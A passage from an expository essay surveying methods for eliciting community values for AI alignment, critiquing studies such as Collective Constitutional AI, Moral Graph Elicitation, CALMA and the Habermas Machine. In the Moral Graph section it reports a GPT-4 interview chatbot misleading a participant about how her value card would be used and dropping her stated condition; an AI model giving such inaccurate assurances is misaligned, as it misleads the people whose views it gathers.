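| 1 | Individuals, online | Nothing | £8.86 | |
| 2 | Individuals, workshop | Information | £9.22 | +4% |
| 3 | Groups, workshop | Information | £5.72 | −35% |
| 4 | Individuals, workshop | Information and storytelling | £7.28 | −18% |
| 5 | Groups, workshop | Information and storytelling | £4.30 | −51% |

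Kenter and colleagues summarise the individual workshop values as falling between the survey and group values. That holds for stage 4 and for the average of stages 2 and 4 (£8.25), but not for stage 2 alone, where individuals offered slightly more than they had online. The large drops came when participants moved from individual to group answers, by 38% the first time and 41% the second.

Participants didn't seem to care less about the sea by the end. In the survey, habitat type had made almost no difference to how much they offered, but in the workshops nine habitats affected the amount. They also gave more weight to bans on dredging and trawling, and in the last group stage they valued sites less if some anglers or divers couldn't reach them. Kenter and colleagues attributed the lower amounts to closer scrutiny, and participants often remarked that they could spend each pound only once.

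The stories included things that a payment card could not record. A freediver said of their companions, "we have such trust in each other", which is a relational value. An angler described taking groups of children and teenagers fishing, including a 17-year-old who had been to the beach only twice in his life.

### A fair price is a different question

The groups and the individuals answered different questions. The individual form asked people how much they themselves would be willing to donate, and reminded them to think of their household income. Facilitators asked the groups, "What would be a fair donation to ask anglers and divers?" Even without any group discussion, a well-paid diver might happily give £15 herself and still think £5 is a fair amount to ask of everyone, including an apprentice who fishes from the pier.

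Kenter and colleagues acknowledge that the fair-price wording led people to think about justice. They also mention research in which people overestimated their own generosity and judged others less favourably. That tendency could make people give a lower price for everybody than for themselves, even without any discussion.

Only about a third of the data from the group stages comes from consensus. When a workshop didn't reach consensus, its members voted and were instructed on the form to record their own vote, not the result. The rest of the data therefore consists of individual votes, cast after a discussion, on what everybody should pay. So in most of the data, what people were asked about had changed completely, but they were still answering as individuals.

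The average rose from £5.72 in stage 3 to £7.28 in stage 4, when the question returned to people's own donations, and fell again when the fair price came back. This is decent evidence that the switch mattered. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so people may have grown tired or stingy over the four hours, but a steady decline would have put stage 4 below stage 3. The effect of the new wording can't be separated from the effect of the discussion, because the two always changed together.

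The order of the stages is a bigger problem for the claim that storytelling lowered individual offers. By stage 4, participants had already discussed fair prices, which averaged £5.72, and may still have had those figures in mind. Kenter and colleagues used new sites in the second round partly to prevent this, but people can remember a number without remembering the site. The paper describes no control group that spent the afternoon without deliberating, and nobody answered the fair-price question alone before hearing what others thought.

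The sample also shrank from 95 people to 52 after Kenter and colleagues excluded the 45% who gave a protest answer at some stage, for example because they thought taxes should pay. The share who protested that the money should come from elsewhere rose from 15% in the survey to 26% in the first part of the workshop. The analysis therefore leaves out some of the people whose answers the workshop may have changed most. Kenter and colleagues suggest that a few outspoken protesters may have encouraged others, which would itself be a group effect.

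In the online survey, participants rated 14 statements about what marine sites did for their well-being, such as whether visiting cleared their heads. These ratings predicted the fair prices at both group stages, but not the amounts that people offered for themselves. Kenter and colleagues infer that group values may reflect people's welfare better. Participants gave the ratings before the workshops, so the discussion can't have influenced them. But the ratings might also predict the fair prices people would give alone, so the result doesn't yet favour asking people together.

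They also argue that social pressure doesn't explain the change. People who said that those important to them supported marine conservation gave lower amounts in the workshops, although a wish to please should have led them to give more. But the survey items concern "people important to me", presumably family and friends, so they are weak evidence about pressure from the other people in the room. Kenter and colleagues also cite a related study of the Inner Forth in Scotland, where amounts were lower after deliberation too, but that study also used a fair price, so it may well have the same problem.

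### Seven kinds of shared value

"Shared value" can mean a value that a group states together, or a value that concerns the group. *What are shared and social values of ecosystems?* (Kenter, O'Brien and colleagues, 2015), an earlier paper in the same line of research, distinguishes seven types of shared value, which can overlap.

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transcendental | A principle or life goal that applies across situations | Honesty |
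| Cultural or societal | What a society holds to be worthwhile | Tea-drinking in Britain |
| Communal | What members of a community value in common | Local attachment to the Forest of Dean |
| Group | What a group states as a whole when someone asks it | The verdict of a citizens' jury |
| Deliberated | What people arrive at by deliberating | A diver's offer after a workshop discussion |
| Other-regarding | Concern for other people or other species | Wanting future generations to enjoy the coast |
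| Value to society | Benefit to society as a whole | What a government should spend on a wetland |

Communal and group values are defined by who provides them, deliberated values by the procedure, and value to society by what the judgement is about. Kenter and colleagues illustrate the difference with the restoration of a wetland. If 100,000 people would each pay £10 to restore it, their offers add up to £1 million. One person alone might also say that the government should spend £1 million on it. The first figure is a total of private offers, while the second is one individual's view about public spending. A group could reach the same figure by discussion, which would change who gives the answer but not what it is about.

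They also cite the philosopher Mark Sagoff's idea that people have one set of preferences as consumers ("I want") and another as citizens ("society should"). If he is right, the two wetland figures could easily differ even when the same people give both.

The 2011 dispute over England's public forests shows how asking about the wrong thing can spoil a consultation. The government asked for comments on a plan to sell some of the forests and hand others to charities, then cancelled the consultation after three weeks of protest. A major complaint was that it had never asked whether people were content with the existing ownership. Kenter and colleagues credit the public debate that followed with bringing out values about fairness and access. The debate no doubt helped, but half a million people also individually signed a petition, so many of them could evidently object to the plan without attending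 a meeting.

### The same streets, rated alone and together

Street Review, a project in Montréal, avoids the main flaw of the marine study because people rated the same pictures on the same criteria alone and in groups. Mushkani (2026) reports in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* that interviews with 28 residents produced more than 600 descriptions of what makes a street welcoming or unwelcoming. The researchers reduced these to four criteria: accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity. Twelve people then rated pictures of 20 streets, taken from 60 vantage points, on their own. Afterward, they discussed the pictures in three small groups with a facilitator and recorded a collective rating.

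The group ratings were not simply averages of the individual ones. According to Mushkani, some discussions led people to reinterpret a criterion, notice different details in the picture, or revise an earlier rating. In the earlier article on the project (Mushkani and Koseki, 2025, *Street review*), a participant whose mother uses a wheelchair says, "Even a small flight of stairs means we have to turn around." Someone who had given a street full marks for its cafés might look at the doorways again after hearing that.

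That would be learning, but the project offers no way to check how often it happened. Mushkani gives figures for how closely the four criteria correlate and how well a computer model predicts the ratings, but describes the gap between individual and group ratings only in words, without saying whether groups rated higher or lower, or by how much. Everyone also rated the pictures alone first, so seeing them a second time, rather than the discussion, could have changed some ratings.

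The AI model may not have been trained on the group verdicts. Mushkani and Koseki report that they averaged the twelve raters' scores within six demographic groups, such as elderly women and people with impaired mobility, and used the averages as training labels. That is an average of two people per group, if nobody belonged to more than one. On pictures not used in training, the model accounted for 89% of the variation in the labels. This is a good result for prediction, but it only measures how well the model reproduces averages within demographic categories, whose members need not share any practice. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which has a chapter on the project, describes the sessions as a way to study both convergence and lasting disagreement. Mushkani wants cities to record any disagreement that remains after discussion and to restrict the use of the maps accordingly.

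### Eight groups and a secret ballot

Asking people in private after a group discussion helps show whether they changed their minds or only their answers. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) did this in *Better Together?*, a study of 43 people with no expertise in AI. Participants decided whether Austria's public employment agency should use an algorithm that scores job-seekers' chances of finding work. The algorithm is real, but the agency never put it into use. Thirty-one people worked in eight groups and 12 worked alone, all with the same 36 cards explaining the system. Group members voted secretly, discussed the cards, made a joint decision and then voted secretly again.

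The votes in the paper's table of decisions add up as follows.

| Group | Secret "yes" votes before | Joint decision | Secret "yes" votes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 4 | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| B | 3 of 4 | No | 0 of 4 |
| C | 0 of 3 | No | 1 of 3 |
| D | 0 of 3 | No | 1 of 3 |
| E | 0 of 3 | No | 1 of 3 |
| F | 4 of 5 | No | 3 of 5 |
| G | 2 of 4 | No | 1 of 4 |
| H | 0 of 5 | No | 0 of 5 |

Groups A, B and F decided against the majority of their members' first votes. A developer who had polled the members separately at the start and gone with the majority would have got the opposite answer in all three cases.

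In both groups A and B, three of the four members switched to the side that one person had started on. The final secret vote was unanimous, for the system in group A and against it in group B. The discussions were quite different. In group B, a member who had first voted for the system read how it weighted people's characteristics and was shocked that it favoured men over women and counted caring duties only for women. Another member replied, "Those are strong arguments." In group A, one member argued that a flawed system was better than a counsellor who dislikes you, and another thought the technology was coming whatever they decided. A third then agreed to vote yes, "not because I've changed my mind, but because I want an overall solution", and the fourth said yes while still leaning towards no.

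Schmude and colleagues compare group A's discussion to *groupthink*, in which people put agreement ahead of examining alternatives, but they hesitate to use the label because several of the usual signs were missing. They also point out that the member who changed group B's view had a great deal of influence, and wonder what would have happened if that member had argued the other way. So group B may have deferred to a confident speaker, even though it gave good reasons.

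The conformity objection to asking groups is that members may change their answers because disagreeing is uncomfortable or could hurt them, without changing their minds. If many members do this, a developer learns from the group's answer which members were persuasive or stubborn that day.

A secret ballot only partly solves the problem. The two reluctant members of group A also voted yes in secret, minutes after saying aloud that they weren't convinced. They may have changed their minds, or wanted to be consistent with what they had just said. They were also retired, and one remarked that the system would no longer affect them. Group F, by contrast, rejected the system although three of its five members still favoured it in secret, so recording only the group's "no" would have misrepresented what most of its members thought. A joint decision could come with conditions attached, which may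 explain part of the mismatch.

The 12 people who worked alone make a rough comparison group. About a third of them favoured the system at the start, much as in the groups. Two of them then changed their vote, compared with 11 of the 31 group members. Of those 11, eight moved towards their group's decision and three moved away from it. This suggests that discussion changed more votes than the cards alone did, but the numbers are tiny, the participants weren't assigned at random, and Schmude and colleagues don't generalise from the results. Discussion also didn't always leave people better informed, since those who worked alone did better on test questions about the system, and several of them read as many cards as a whole group did.

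### Separating learning from conformity

Showing people how others voted, without the reasons, may not isolate conformity, because the votes themselves can be relevant information. In the earlier forum example with mixed comments, a member does better to write gently when she expects more than 40% of the others to do so. If she expects 30% and then sees half vote for gentle comments, she should switch to writing gently, even though nobody has pressured her.

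That difficulty mostly goes away if the experimenter asks which practice the whole forum should have, because the member's answer then doesn't depend on guessing what the others will do. She might still take the others' votes as evidence that gentle criticism helps writers, but it would be more suspicious if her answer changed after she saw only a vote count.

A good design would fix the wording of that question and assign members at random to different conditions:

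- Some answer a second time alone, which picks up the effect of having longer to think.
- Some read other members' reasons, with no names or vote counts, or a summary of those reasons by an AI system.
- Some see the vote count without the reasons.
- Some discuss the question face to face and vote by a show of hands.
- Some have the same discussion but vote in secret.

In an invented example, 40% choose the gentle practice after a second look alone, 52% after reading the reasons, and 43% after seeing the count. After a discussion, 65% choose it by a show of hands but only 54% by secret ballot. Reasons alone would then raise the share by about 12 percentage points, and voting in public after a discussion would raise it by 11 compared with voting in secret. Asking people privately a month later would show whether the change lasted. Neither the marine study nor Street Review allows any of these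 comparisons.

The experimenter should also vary the wording of the question separately from whether people answer alone or in a group. The marine researchers could easily have done this by asking a random half of their 1,683 online respondents for a fair price. If these people, answering alone, had also named about £5, the wording would have explained most of the apparent group effect.

Such experiments need many groups, and not just many people, because members of the same group influence each other. If $n$ people sit in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ measures how alike the answers within a group are (from 0 for no more alike than strangers' to 1 for identical), they are worth roughly

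$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent respondents. Suppose the 52 people in the marine analysis were spread evenly over the 11 workshops, and that $\rho$ was 0.5 in the group stages. They would then count for about 18. Where a workshop reached consensus, $\rho$ is 1 and the whole group counts once. Kenter and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical model didn't allow for this. Street Review had only three groups, so each street received three collective ratings at most.

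Organisers can reduce conformity as well as measure it. The marine workshops had two facilitators who tried to restrain dominant participants. Schmude and colleagues suggest that group A might have done better with someone assigned to argue the other side.

People can also conform when they answer alone. Suppose the forum's members all dislike bluntness, but each believes the others enjoy it and says "blunt" on the private form to avoid seeming soft. At a meeting, one of them admits that she prefers gentle comments, and the rest agree. The group's answer would then differ from the private ones because the meeting had removed a pressure to conform. To detect this, the developer would have to ask every member beforehand what she prefers and what she thinks the others prefer, and check whether her guess was wrong.

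## How can a community be asked what it values?

The forum's developer now knows to ask which practice the whole forum should have, instead of how each member wants her own comments drafted. Someone still has to write the questions, choose who answers them, turn the answers into a form that can train a model, and then decide whether to use the result.

Most designers of procedures for asking a community what it values start by treating the community as a collection of individuals. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) does this explicitly, defining the will of humanity as the set of every person's considered preferences about the future and representing it as a matrix with one row per person. It mentions the alternative view that only a collective will should count, such as judgements people reach by deliberating together, but leaves that view out of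 its definition. The procedures researchers have tried differ mainly in how much people learn about each other's views before their preferences are combined.

### Voting on rules for a chatbot

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with *Constitutional AI*. The developer writes a list of principles, known as a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge which of two answers is better. This replaces some of the work of human labelers. Because the principles are ordinary English sentences, people outside the company can write them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a joint project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried this.

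They defined the public as adults in the United States and recruited 1,002 of them through a survey company, aiming for a sample that matched the population in age, gender, income and geography. The company's tools didn't allow them to match it on race. They also screened out people who hadn't read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. But in a March 2023 survey, only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter removed people who may have to deal with chatbots even if they haven't followed the news about them.

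Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements. The instructions asked for rules for an AI chatbot, so participants were judging shared rules, but each person answered alone, without discussion. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 30 statements before they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 per participant (the paper gives 34, which doesn't fit its totals).

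Moderation reduced the statements to 275. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and insults, as well as requests that couldn't be met through a constitution, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". Whoever wrote that had a clear view about what an AI system should do, but it was excluded because the procedure could only change how a model chooses between answers.

To choose among the rest, Huang and colleagues used a score called *group-aware consensus*. Software sorted the participants into clusters of people who had voted alike, which produced two groups of 708 and 386 people (more than 1,002 in total, which the paper doesn't explain). The score of a statement $s$ multiplies the estimated shares of each group $g$ that agree with it:

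$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Suppose everyone in the larger group agrees with a statement, but only 70% of the smaller group does. About 89% of all participants agree, and the statement scores 1 × 0.70, or 0.70. If 86% of each group agrees with another statement, it has less support overall but scores 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74. The cutoff was 0.723, so the second statement would get in and the first would not. This gives some protection to a minority defined by its opinions, but that minority need not be a community, since people who vote alike on a website may share no ties or practices.

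Huang and colleagues based the cutoff on Anthropic's constitution. They counted 95 distinct ideas in it and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 as well, mainly so that the training process would work as usual. They merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction. For instance, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

They then trained one model on the public's constitution and an otherwise identical model on Anthropic's. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about equally well on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. Human raters found the two models about equally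 helpful. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution scored 22 Elo points higher on harmlessness, which is barely statistically significant and corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. However, the paper labels this score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is unclear which model was less harmful.

On opinion-poll questions, the public's model gave answers that were slightly less similar to Americans' answers, by two to three percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. People can want an AI system to behave differently from themselves, so a developer shouldn't judge a model by how closely it imitates the people it serves.

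The paper acknowledges that none of these tests directly measures whether the model follows its constitution. But the differences between the models are consistent with their two constitutions. For example, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the scientific consensus, while the other declined to answer.

The main weakness of a consensus score is that it favors statements every group accepts and filters out the ones they dispute. On the forum, everyone would vote for "comments should help the writer." If the clusters matched the two camps, with 60 members for bluntness and 40 for gentleness, "comments should be blunt" would score 1 × 0, or 0, and so would its opposite. The forum's constitution would therefore leave out the one dispute that made the developer ask. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree about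 how to apply it, and that they left conflicts between principles to the model. They also report that participants mostly agreed with each other, but agreement is easier when the statements are broad.

### From a slogan to a value card

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) quote statements from the public exercise, including "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun". They doubt that a vote for either reveals a particular value. Their alternative, Moral Graph Elicitation, follows Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and that aren't merely instrumental. For example, someone choosing a restaurant where she can reconnect with an old friend might consider whether it is open that evening and whether it allows for the intimacy she wants from the friendship. Both are criteria,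 but only the second is a value.

Five hundred Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, took part in the study. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent who can't get a 10-year-old to do his homework, and one from someone who wants to know which weapons the January 6 rioters used. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If the participant answered with a rule or slogan, the chatbot asked about a time they had faced such a choice, or about someone they admired and what that person had paid attention to.

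The chatbot summarised the conversation on a *value card*, which has a title, a one-line instruction and a short list of things to pay attention to. Under the card "Igniting Curiosity", for example, ChatGPT should look for signs of real interest and for chances to guide the user towards a passion. Participants could ask for changes, and almost all (97%) ended up with a card. The system then merged cards that meant the same thing, which left 85 values.

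In the forum example, this kind of interview could keep the unanimous but misleading "blunt" picks out of the training data. A member who writes bluntly only because everyone else does is following an instrumental criterion, which the chatbot is supposed to leave off her card. The interview might instead reveal that she wants her comments to encourage people.

The interview may also remove what a community cares about most. At the start of one published transcript, a woman says of the abortion question, "Don't do it. Life is sacred to God," a norm she means for everyone. After several rounds of questions about her own life, the chatbot offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users keep to their religious beliefs. She accepted this for Christians but objected that helping people follow other religions would violate her faith. The chatbot answered that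 the card was specific to her and "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". She still submitted it only on the condition that it applied to fellow Christians.

But the exercise was meant to build one shared guide to how ChatGPT should respond. The chatbot had misled her about the beneficiary, and the instruction on her card left out her condition. A human facilitator might have made the same mistake, but the chatbot could repeat it in hundreds of conversations that no other participant would hear.

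Klingefjord and colleagues regard the move from slogans to personal experience as a strength, because it gives opponents something to understand in each other. They also found no correlation between how ideological someone's first answer was and how well she felt represented at the end, which suggests people didn't feel tricked. But someone can feel well represented by a card because the chatbot assured her it meant what she wanted.

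### Is the top card a shared value?

In the second half of the procedure, participants compare cards. Someone considers a new value *wiser* than an old one in a given context if, once she has learned to choose by the new value, she no longer needs the old one. The new value may clarify what really mattered about the old one, or balance it against another concern. GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a person moves from one card to another, and each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser. If most said yes, the *moral graph* gained an arrow from the old card to the new one.

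The homework question produced cards about instilling discipline, igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. Participants agreed that moving from discipline to curiosity was a gain in wisdom, because both are meant to give a sense of achievement and curiosity does so more effectively. They did not see a similar gain between curiosity and the family environment, which are important in different ways. The graph therefore has an arrow between the discipline and curiosity cards but does not rank curiosity against the family environment.

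Klingefjord and colleagues pick the best card for a context using PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages. A card's score is the share of time a reader would spend on it if she started at a random card, kept following arrows to wiser cards, and sometimes jumped to a card at random.

Suppose the forum's members produce three cards about commenting on first drafts. "Plain Verdicts" comes from 60 interviews, "Safe Openings" from 39, and "Usable Criticism", which tells the reader to look for the fault that the writer could fix next, from only one. Most of the members who read the stories say that someone who moves from Plain Verdicts to Safe Openings grows wiser, and so does someone who moves from Safe Openings to Usable Criticism. Nobody compares the first card with the third. If the reader jumps 15% of the time (a common setting), and also whenever she reaches a card with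 no outgoing arrow, the scores satisfy

$$P = 0.05 + 0.85\,\frac{U}{3}, \quad S = 0.05 + 0.85\left(P + \frac{U}{3}\right), \quad U = 0.05 + 0.85\left(S + \frac{U}{3}\right)$$

The solution is about 0.18 for Plain Verdicts, 0.34 for Safe Openings and 0.47 for Usable Criticism.

| Card | Members who hold it | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Verdicts | 60 | 0.18 |
| Safe Openings | 39 | 0.34 |
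| Usable Criticism | 1 | 0.47 |

The winning value is one member's own, shared only in the sense that others judged it wiser than one of its rivals. Klingefjord and colleagues intend this, because they want good ideas to rise even if few people start with them. In their example from the abortion question, "Informed Autonomy" was the most common card among participants who had had or considered an abortion. As more comparisons came in, its PageRank position improved while its position by direct votes slipped a little. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and only about 13 of the 60 conversations (22%) produced that card.

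The method therefore ranks personal values by other people's judgement. That can be what a community needs, for instance when an experienced member has worked out how to be honest without crushing anyone. But the method can't establish that a practice exists or that members expect it of each other. Even if a card is about trust among members, the developer would still have to ask them whether they trust each other and what they count as a breach.

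The arrows also rest on few votes. With three stories each, 500 people could cast at most 1,500 votes, and the finished graph had 100 arrows. That is an average of at most 15 votes per arrow, and fewer if some votes went to comparisons that produced no arrow. The ranking also assumes that if Usable Criticism beats Safe Openings and Safe Openings beats Plain Verdicts, then Usable Criticism beats Plain Verdicts. Members might deny this if asked.

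GPT-4's stories are a more serious problem. Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write each story to make a change in values seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, then counted participants' agreement as evidence that the change was a gain. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. One could test this by writing an equally persuasive story for the opposite change and showing each version to a random half of the participants. If people approved of whichever version they saw, the votes would mostly measure GPT-4's skill at writing stories.

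About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their card had ended up in a fair position. In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues take the second figure to show that participants endorsed the wiser card over their own, but people can accept a result as fair and still disagree with it. Separate samples of 300 people who used Polis gave lower ratings on every relevant question. All of these ratings concern the process and the graph, because the researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph.

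### Letting a group choose the criteria

Both of these procedures ask how an AI system should behave. A developer may first need to know what criteria a community would use to judge its answers. Standard tests use criteria that researchers chose, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. *CALMA* (Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a way for a group to derive its own criteria, and a trial of it on an AI assistant that teaches history to high-school students.

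One group consisted of 11 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), all US citizens, and the other of 15 working professionals from India. Both groups first learned grounded theory, a social science technique in which people build categories from the material instead of starting with a fixed list. They then chatted with the assistant about any history they liked and labelled its answers in their own words. The MIT students' labels for a bland paragraph about Thanksgiving included "factual", "dry", "racially biased" and "American viewpoint". Finally, six of the students met in person and 12 of the Indian professionals met online to agree on a list of criteria with definitions.

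| Matter | MIT group | Indian group |
|---|---|---|
| Whose history | Cultural context, including minority and majority perspectives | Inclusiveness, including coloniser and colonised |
| Evidence | A range of sources | Facts, with the sources of power behind them |
| Feeling | Empathy with the user's experience | Compassion towards the user and the subject |
| Errors | Admitting gaps in knowledge | Catching a false premise in the question |
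| Tone | No separate criterion | Not telling the user how to think |

Dialogue helped people say what they meant. Both groups had used the label "bias", but the Indian participants mostly meant religious and colonial bias, whereas the MIT students meant racial and cultural framing. Counting labels would have made the groups appear to agree. In another exchange, a participant recalled learning at school that Gutenberg invented the printing press and finding out later about earlier Korean and Chinese printing. Another participant thought it was fine to tell an American student who asked about the first president only about George Washington, but wanted an answer about printing to cover more than the West. The two were working out when a local answer is good enough, which a pairwise choice could hardly have captured.

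The pilot is much weaker evidence about how the two populations differ. The Indian group produced 11 criteria and the MIT group six, but the Indian group was twice as large, met online and lost time to technical problems. Two of its criteria, specificity and completeness, require an answer to cover all key aspects of the matter, and the group would probably have merged them in a longer meeting. Soni and colleagues say they didn't choose the groups to be representative. For a real application, they suggest recruiting teachers and students, who would be the ones to benefit from the assistant.

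The researchers designed the process to limit their own influence, mainly by letting participants choose the topics and the words, but some influence remained. Early participants labelled parts of answers "introduction" or "summary", so the researchers changed the training until people produced labels about values. The data would have been useless without that change, but it meant participants had to learn what counted as an interesting answer. The researchers also arranged everyone's labels by meaning on a shared board before the discussion. As a partial safeguard, participants ranked the criteria alone before and after the meeting. Comparing the two rankings could show how much the group had changed their views, but the paper gives no figures for this.

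Shared criteria can also hide a dispute. Both camps on the forum could agree to judge comments by their frankness, even if one wanted more of it and the other less. A participant in the pilot similarly said that people notice a value because of where they stand on it. A developer would need another procedure to find out which end of each scale the community prefers.

### A statement that five people can endorse

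A group can also try to write down its shared views. This works badly in meetings where a few people dominate, and human facilitators cost money. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built an AI mediator at Google DeepMind to help groups do this, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it the Habermas Machine after the German theorist Jürgen Habermas, who held that agreement emerges when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions.

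Small groups, usually of five people in the UK, took up policy questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. For each question the procedure took about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predictions to choose the drafts that members see.
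3. The members rank these drafts themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
4. Each person privately criticises the winner, and the machine writes revised statements that take the criticisms into account.
5. The members rank the revisions, then choose between the best revision and the original winner.

The respondents answer individually and never talk to each other. They give their views on what the country should do, and the result is a paragraph that the group has endorsed.

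Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. They made one random member of each group the mediator, with training and a cash bonus for winning statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after a correction for length. The comparison shows that the machine can beat a briefly trained amateur at writing a statement, but it provides little evidence about professional mediators, who can also ask people what they mean.

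In three sets of groups, people preferred the statement revised after their critiques to the first version 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it because it came later and they had put work into it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the revised statements came from a version of the machine that wasn't given them. Groups ranked the statements that used the critiques above those that didn't. This is better evidence that people's contributions improved the result than most participatory studies offer.

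It is harder to judge how the machine's statements treat minorities. Outside raters thought these statements captured the majority view better than the human-written ones, and saw no difference in whether they included the minority view. According to the article's summary, outside raters also judged the machine's statements fairer, but the detailed results show no significant difference in how fairly they summarised the opinions. Tessler and colleagues also found that the revised statements incorporated criticisms from the minority.

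Members' own positions also moved closer together, and support for the majority position grew. Conformity might explain this, but knowing what others thought wasn't enough by itself, since positions didn't converge when people read each other's opinions without a mediator. Members may have found in the statement a position they could honestly share, or its fluent prose may have persuaded them. Tessler and colleagues found that bias in the AI didn't account for the shifts, which makes the first of these two explanations somewhat more likely.

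For the forum, the machine might produce a paragraph saying that comments should be honest about faults and take account of how far along a draft is. This is more useful than "comments should help the writer", and a developer could add it to a constitution. But because the machine is designed to produce statements that people endorse, it may blur their disagreements. Critiques counteract this if members who care about a detail insist on it.

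*Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. This objection matters when the values concern relationships. The divers in the earlier study told each other stories about trust, and telling them mattered partly because the others were listening. In the Habermas Machine's sessions, only the software reads everyone's opinion. Members who are afraid of each other may prefer that, but it gives them no practice in disagreeing.

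### Who decides what happens to the answers?

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the company's Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave, with the views of about 1,000 people. The participants came from 19 countries, with about a third living in the United States, and all had to read English. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably differ, ranked four possible answers to each by personal preference, and explained the ranking.

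An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with it about 80% of the time, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories. As OpenAI points out, the ranking model had been trained on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

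Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed some and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't go back to the participants to check that the proposals expressed what they had meant. It also says that changes to the highest-level rules were less likely to succeed.

In this arrangement, people give their views but have no power to decide, and the organisation that asked for those views may ignore them. The same was true of the other procedures, but it mattered less there.

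| Procedure | Who set the questions | Who settled the output | What the output changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Participants, after 21 starting statements | Votes, with a cutoff from the researchers | A model trained for the study |
| Moral Graph Elicitation | Researchers | Votes on stories by GPT-4 | No trained model at publication |
| CALMA | Participants, within a use that the researchers chose | Group discussion | No trained model |
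| Habermas Machine | Researchers, with an AI system | Participants' rankings of AI drafts | A statement and some opinions |
| OpenAI's public input | OpenAI | OpenAI's reviewers | The rules for its commercial models |

Participants had the least control in the one exercise that affected a widely used product. OpenAI can reasonably argue that a thousand people who read English have no mandate to decide for everyone else, and that they couldn't see some of the risks the reviewers considered, such as whether a permissive rule would make mass manipulation easier. The company also published the data, so outsiders can check how it interpreted the answers.

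The defence is weaker on one point. OpenAI says it wants more deliberation and expert input before making bigger changes, because the study revealed individual preferences on specific prompts and didn't necessarily account for wider social effects such as large-scale political persuasion. But OpenAI chose to ask people which answer they preferred. It then found that their replies didn't settle what the rule for everyone should be, just as the forum's developer found with the drafting picks. If OpenAI had described the wider effects and asked for a rule, it would have had less reason to set the answers aside.

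OpenAI has said that it wants to continue collecting public feedback of this kind. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes investment in such feedback as a way "to help keep humanity in control" of AI. "Control" is a strong word for a survey whose results the company can reject. To judge whether it fits, one would have to know which changes followed from later rounds and which popular requests OpenAI refused.

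Some researchers think collecting input in advance gives users too small a part. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, asked 12 academics to keep a diary of moments when an AI research assistant's behaviour didn't fit the situation. In four workshops, which mostly grouped people from similar disciplines, the participants discussed the values at risk, such as research integrity, and sketched ways to act on them, including maps and sliders for adjusting the assistant and sometimes refusing to use it. Arzberger and colleagues want users to shape a system's behaviour while they use it, as agents and not just as sources of data. Their participants came from their own academic networks and imagined controls that nobody had yet built. However, users can refuse to use an assistant without a developer's permission, provided their employer doesn't require them to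 use it.

A developer could let a community make a limited decision while keeping its own safety policy. The forum's developer might announce that the assistant will draft gentle comments for three months if 60 of the 100 members vote for it. He would show them the exact instruction before the vote and refuse to use it only if it broke a rule he had already published. Members would then have more reason to think carefully about their answers, but also a reason to exaggerate them.

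## Can a community's values be inferred from its posts and votes?

The forum's members wrote thousands of comments and voted on each other's long before anyone thought of training an assistant on this data. They had no reason to exaggerate for the developer's benefit, and he can collect it without taking up their time. Researchers who try to learn from such records mostly use Reddit, a website with thousands of communities called subreddits, where users post, comment, and vote comments up or down. Each voter reacts alone to one comment at a time, and the researchers hope the vote totals reveal something about the group.

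### From a net score to a preference

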